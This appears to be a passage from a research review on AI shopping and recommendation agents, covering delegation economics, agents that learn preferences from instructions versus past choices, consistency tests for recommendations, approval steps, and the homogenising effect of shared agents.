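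Shoppers benefit less from delegation when their own bias is stronger, because that bias keeps prices low when they choose for themselves. If the shoppers in the example weighed price and quality correctly, sellers would charge $160 and $20 without AI. Delegation with a middle product of quality 1.3 would then raise the average gain from $75 to $93, whereas it lowers the average gain for the biased shoppers from $102 to $93.

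The platform's interests can also conflict with the shoppers'. With a middle product of quality 1.3, the hosted sellers earn $72 per shopper under delegation and $51 under assistance, while shoppers gain $93 under delegation and $115 under assistance. A platform that chose by revenue would offer delegation, which is worse for shoppers. Guo and colleagues find that, in the cases they could compare, a platform free to choose which products it hosts earns at least as much from delegation as from assistance.

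All of this is theory. A real agent would not know each shopper's preferences exactly, and the experiments on order and sales language suggest that it would not rank products perfectly either.

### Instructions or past choices

A user can tell an agent what they want or let it infer this from earlier choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods with 267 people who chose between gambles. Each person made 13 choices and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. One agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, received the choices, and another received the instructions. The person then made 13 new choices, and the researchers counted how many each agent had predicted correctly. Participants did not know about this comparison when they made the new choices, so they had no reason to choose consistently just to help an agent.

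The agent given a person's past choices matched 74% of their new choices, and the agent given written instructions matched 71%. The difference is statistically clear but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. An agent that knew nothing about the person matched 65%. Two past choices worked as well as the written instructions if they came from the more difficult questions. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, matched 75%, so the language model had no advantage over a much simpler method.

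The written instructions did worse mainly because people found it hard to describe their preferences. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's past choices, an agent that followed them matched 73% of that person's choices. People's own instructions were much shorter than Claude's, and mentioned the "highest" prize more and "expected value" less.

Instructions were least useful for people whose choices violated the standard theory of choice under risk. Someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The experiment gave people four opportunities to show inconsistencies of this general kind. Each inconsistency lowered the match by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such preferences are harder to put into words.

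Participants also had to decide which of the two agents would choose for them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 44% picked the worse one, which is close enough to half that they could have been picking at random. Most people chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. The results were similar with GPT-5.4. When an agent received both a person's instructions and their past choices, and the two pointed to different gambles, it followed the instructions 67% of the time with Claude and 49% with GPT.

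A match means only that the agent chose what the person would have chosen. If that choice depended on an irrelevant feature of the menu, matching it may not be in the person's interest, and Bernheim and Rangel's welfare criterion would often not determine which choice to follow. The experiment also doesn't show how much agents could improve, because nobody answered exactly the same question twice.

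### Feasible, consistent and aligned recommendations

A user who cannot see how an agent works can still test its recommendations. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) work out what such tests can prove. In their theory, the agent forms its own interpretation of a menu and recommends the option it ranks highest in that interpretation, which may leave out an option on the menu or include one that is not on offer. For example, a user who asks for a paper from the economics literature might get one from a political science journal, because the agent interprets "economics" more broadly than the user does.

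Kops and Tsakas first assume only that the agent respects inclusion. If one menu contains another, the agent's interpretation of the larger menu contains its interpretation of the smaller one. This assumption rules out, for example, an agent that recommends laptop B when B is the only option, A when the menu is A and B, and B again when the decoy D is added.

1. The agent considers B when B is alone, so it must also consider B when A is available. Recommending A then means that it ranks A above B.
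2. The agent considers A when the menu is A and B, so it must also consider A when D is added. Recommending B then means that it ranks B above A.

No single ranking fits both steps, so a misread menu cannot explain this attraction effect. Kops and Tsakas prove that an agent's recommendations fit their theory if and only if they contain no such cycle of any length. If the agent had never recommended B by itself, the same decoy effect could have arisen simply because the agent overlooked B until D appeared.

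An agent can pass this test without sharing the user's preferences. One that recommends B from every menu fits any ranking, because it may consider only B. To identify the ranking, Kops and Tsakas add a stricter condition called double monotonicity. Under this condition, the agent's interpretation of one menu may contain its interpretation of another only if the first menu contains the second. The agent can still confuse options, but only by swapping their names consistently. A user can discover the swaps by offering each option alone, then work out the agent's ranking and compare it with their own.

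Such an agent is consistent but may recommend options that are not available. Suppose it reads A as B, B as E and E as A, and ranks A first, then B, then E. Offered B and E, it reads the menu as E and A, so it recommends A. To rule this out, Kops and Tsakas require that interpreting a menu a second time changes nothing. A consistent swap meets this requirement only if it leaves every option unchanged, so the agent must read every menu correctly. It also satisfies the usual economic rule of consistency: if it ever recommends A when B is available, it never recommends B when A is available.

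These conditions are hard to check because a full test needs a recommendation from every possible menu, or 1,023 menus for ten options and more than a million for 20. The theory also assumes that the agent always gives the same answer to the same menu, but the experiments found that the order of the options can change the answer. Finally, the theory assumes that the user has one fixed ranking. A buyer who chooses B when one decoy is present and A when another is present has no fixed ranking, so a perfectly consistent agent would have to contradict one of those choices.

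### Asking for approval

In Guo and colleagues' model, a shopper who delegates still approves the purchase, and no bias affects that decision. But asking people for a judgement may itself influence them. In 2024, Scott Humr and Mustafa Canan reported an online experiment in which 192 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. Those who had to judge the advice before deciding trusted the AI more afterwards than those who did not.

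Humr and Canan also found that the two groups' answers violated the law of total probability, which they explain with a quantum model. As with survey questions, a classical model could also fit if answering changes people's minds. For instance, people may want their final decision to agree with what they have just said.

If the result carries over to shopping, a button for agreeing or disagreeing with a recommendation could make users more likely to accept it, even though the button is meant to help them catch mistakes. More trust helps when the advice is good, but a designer who adds an approval step for safety should compare how often users reject bad recommendations with and without that step.

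### Which choices suit delegation?

Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, propose a rule for deciding what to delegate. They argue that delegation works best when users can state their preferences in advance, a machine can check whether the result meets them, and a mistake would do little harm or be easy to reverse. The authors work at the music service Spotify, and the paper does not test their position. The table gives some of their examples.

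| Decision | Can the user state preferences? | Can a machine check the result? | Stakes | Suggested delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Booking a nonstop return flight under $500 | High | High | Low | High |
| Preparing a morning briefing on AI policy | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Choosing family health insurance | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
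| Finding a birthday gift for a sister | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Planning a honeymoon in Japan | Low | Low | High | Minimal |

The insurance example does not fit the rule. It has the same ratings as the morning briefing except for higher stakes, so it should involve less delegation, not more. Perhaps comparing insurance plans takes so much work that people need more help with it. If so, the rule leaves out how well the person would choose without the agent.

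The rule also depends on users knowing what they have left out. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The request is explicit and the agent fulfils it, but the traveller has not thought to mention layovers. A shortlist of three flights would have revealed the problem before the agent bought a ticket.

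Agents do not always check results that can be checked. The tools in Wang's experiment had clear numerical limits, but GPT-5.4-nano still often chose one that was too small when its description contained praise. A separate program that compared the limit with the task would have caught the error. No such program exists for choosing a gift or a honeymoon, and people may form their preferences only as they look at the options, in which case an agent's shortlist is part of the context that shapes what they want.

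### The cost of less varied choices

When many people use the same agent, their choices can become more alike. In shopping experiments by Cherep and colleagues, people chose the higher-rated product 5 percentage points more often than the other, a split of about 52 to 48. The model o4 Mini chose it 81 points more often, a split of about 91 to 9. If all shoppers delegated to that model, a product with a slightly lower rating would lose most of its sales, including sales to people who would have preferred it.

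Training an agent to match people's choices can lead it to pick the most popular option for everyone. Suppose 60% of users would choose laptop A and 40% would choose B, and the agent cannot tell which users are which. If it picks A for everyone, it matches 60% of their choices. If it picks A for a random 60% and B for the rest, it preserves the overall shares but matches only 52% of choices on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who looks only at the match rate will prefer the agent that never picks B.

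The digital twins show how an accuracy score can miss this loss. Across all the studies by Peng and colleagues, twins built from a person's full set of answers were about 75% accurate, and so were twins given only details such as age, sex and income. Twins given no personal information were still 73% accurate. But the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20 with the full set and 0.08 with no personal information, so even the best twins captured little of what distinguished one person from another. The twins' answers also varied less than people's.

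Uniform agents also make the same mistakes. A misleading sentence persuades only some human shoppers because they notice different things, but a sentence that sways one copy of an agent will probably sway most copies, which gives sellers a strong reason to search for it. Showing options in random order would stop the first seller on a list from winning nearly every sale, but it would not bring choices closer to what each user wants. The agent needs information about the individual to do that, and in Ellis and Huang's experiment, 13 past choices raised the match from 65% to only 74%.
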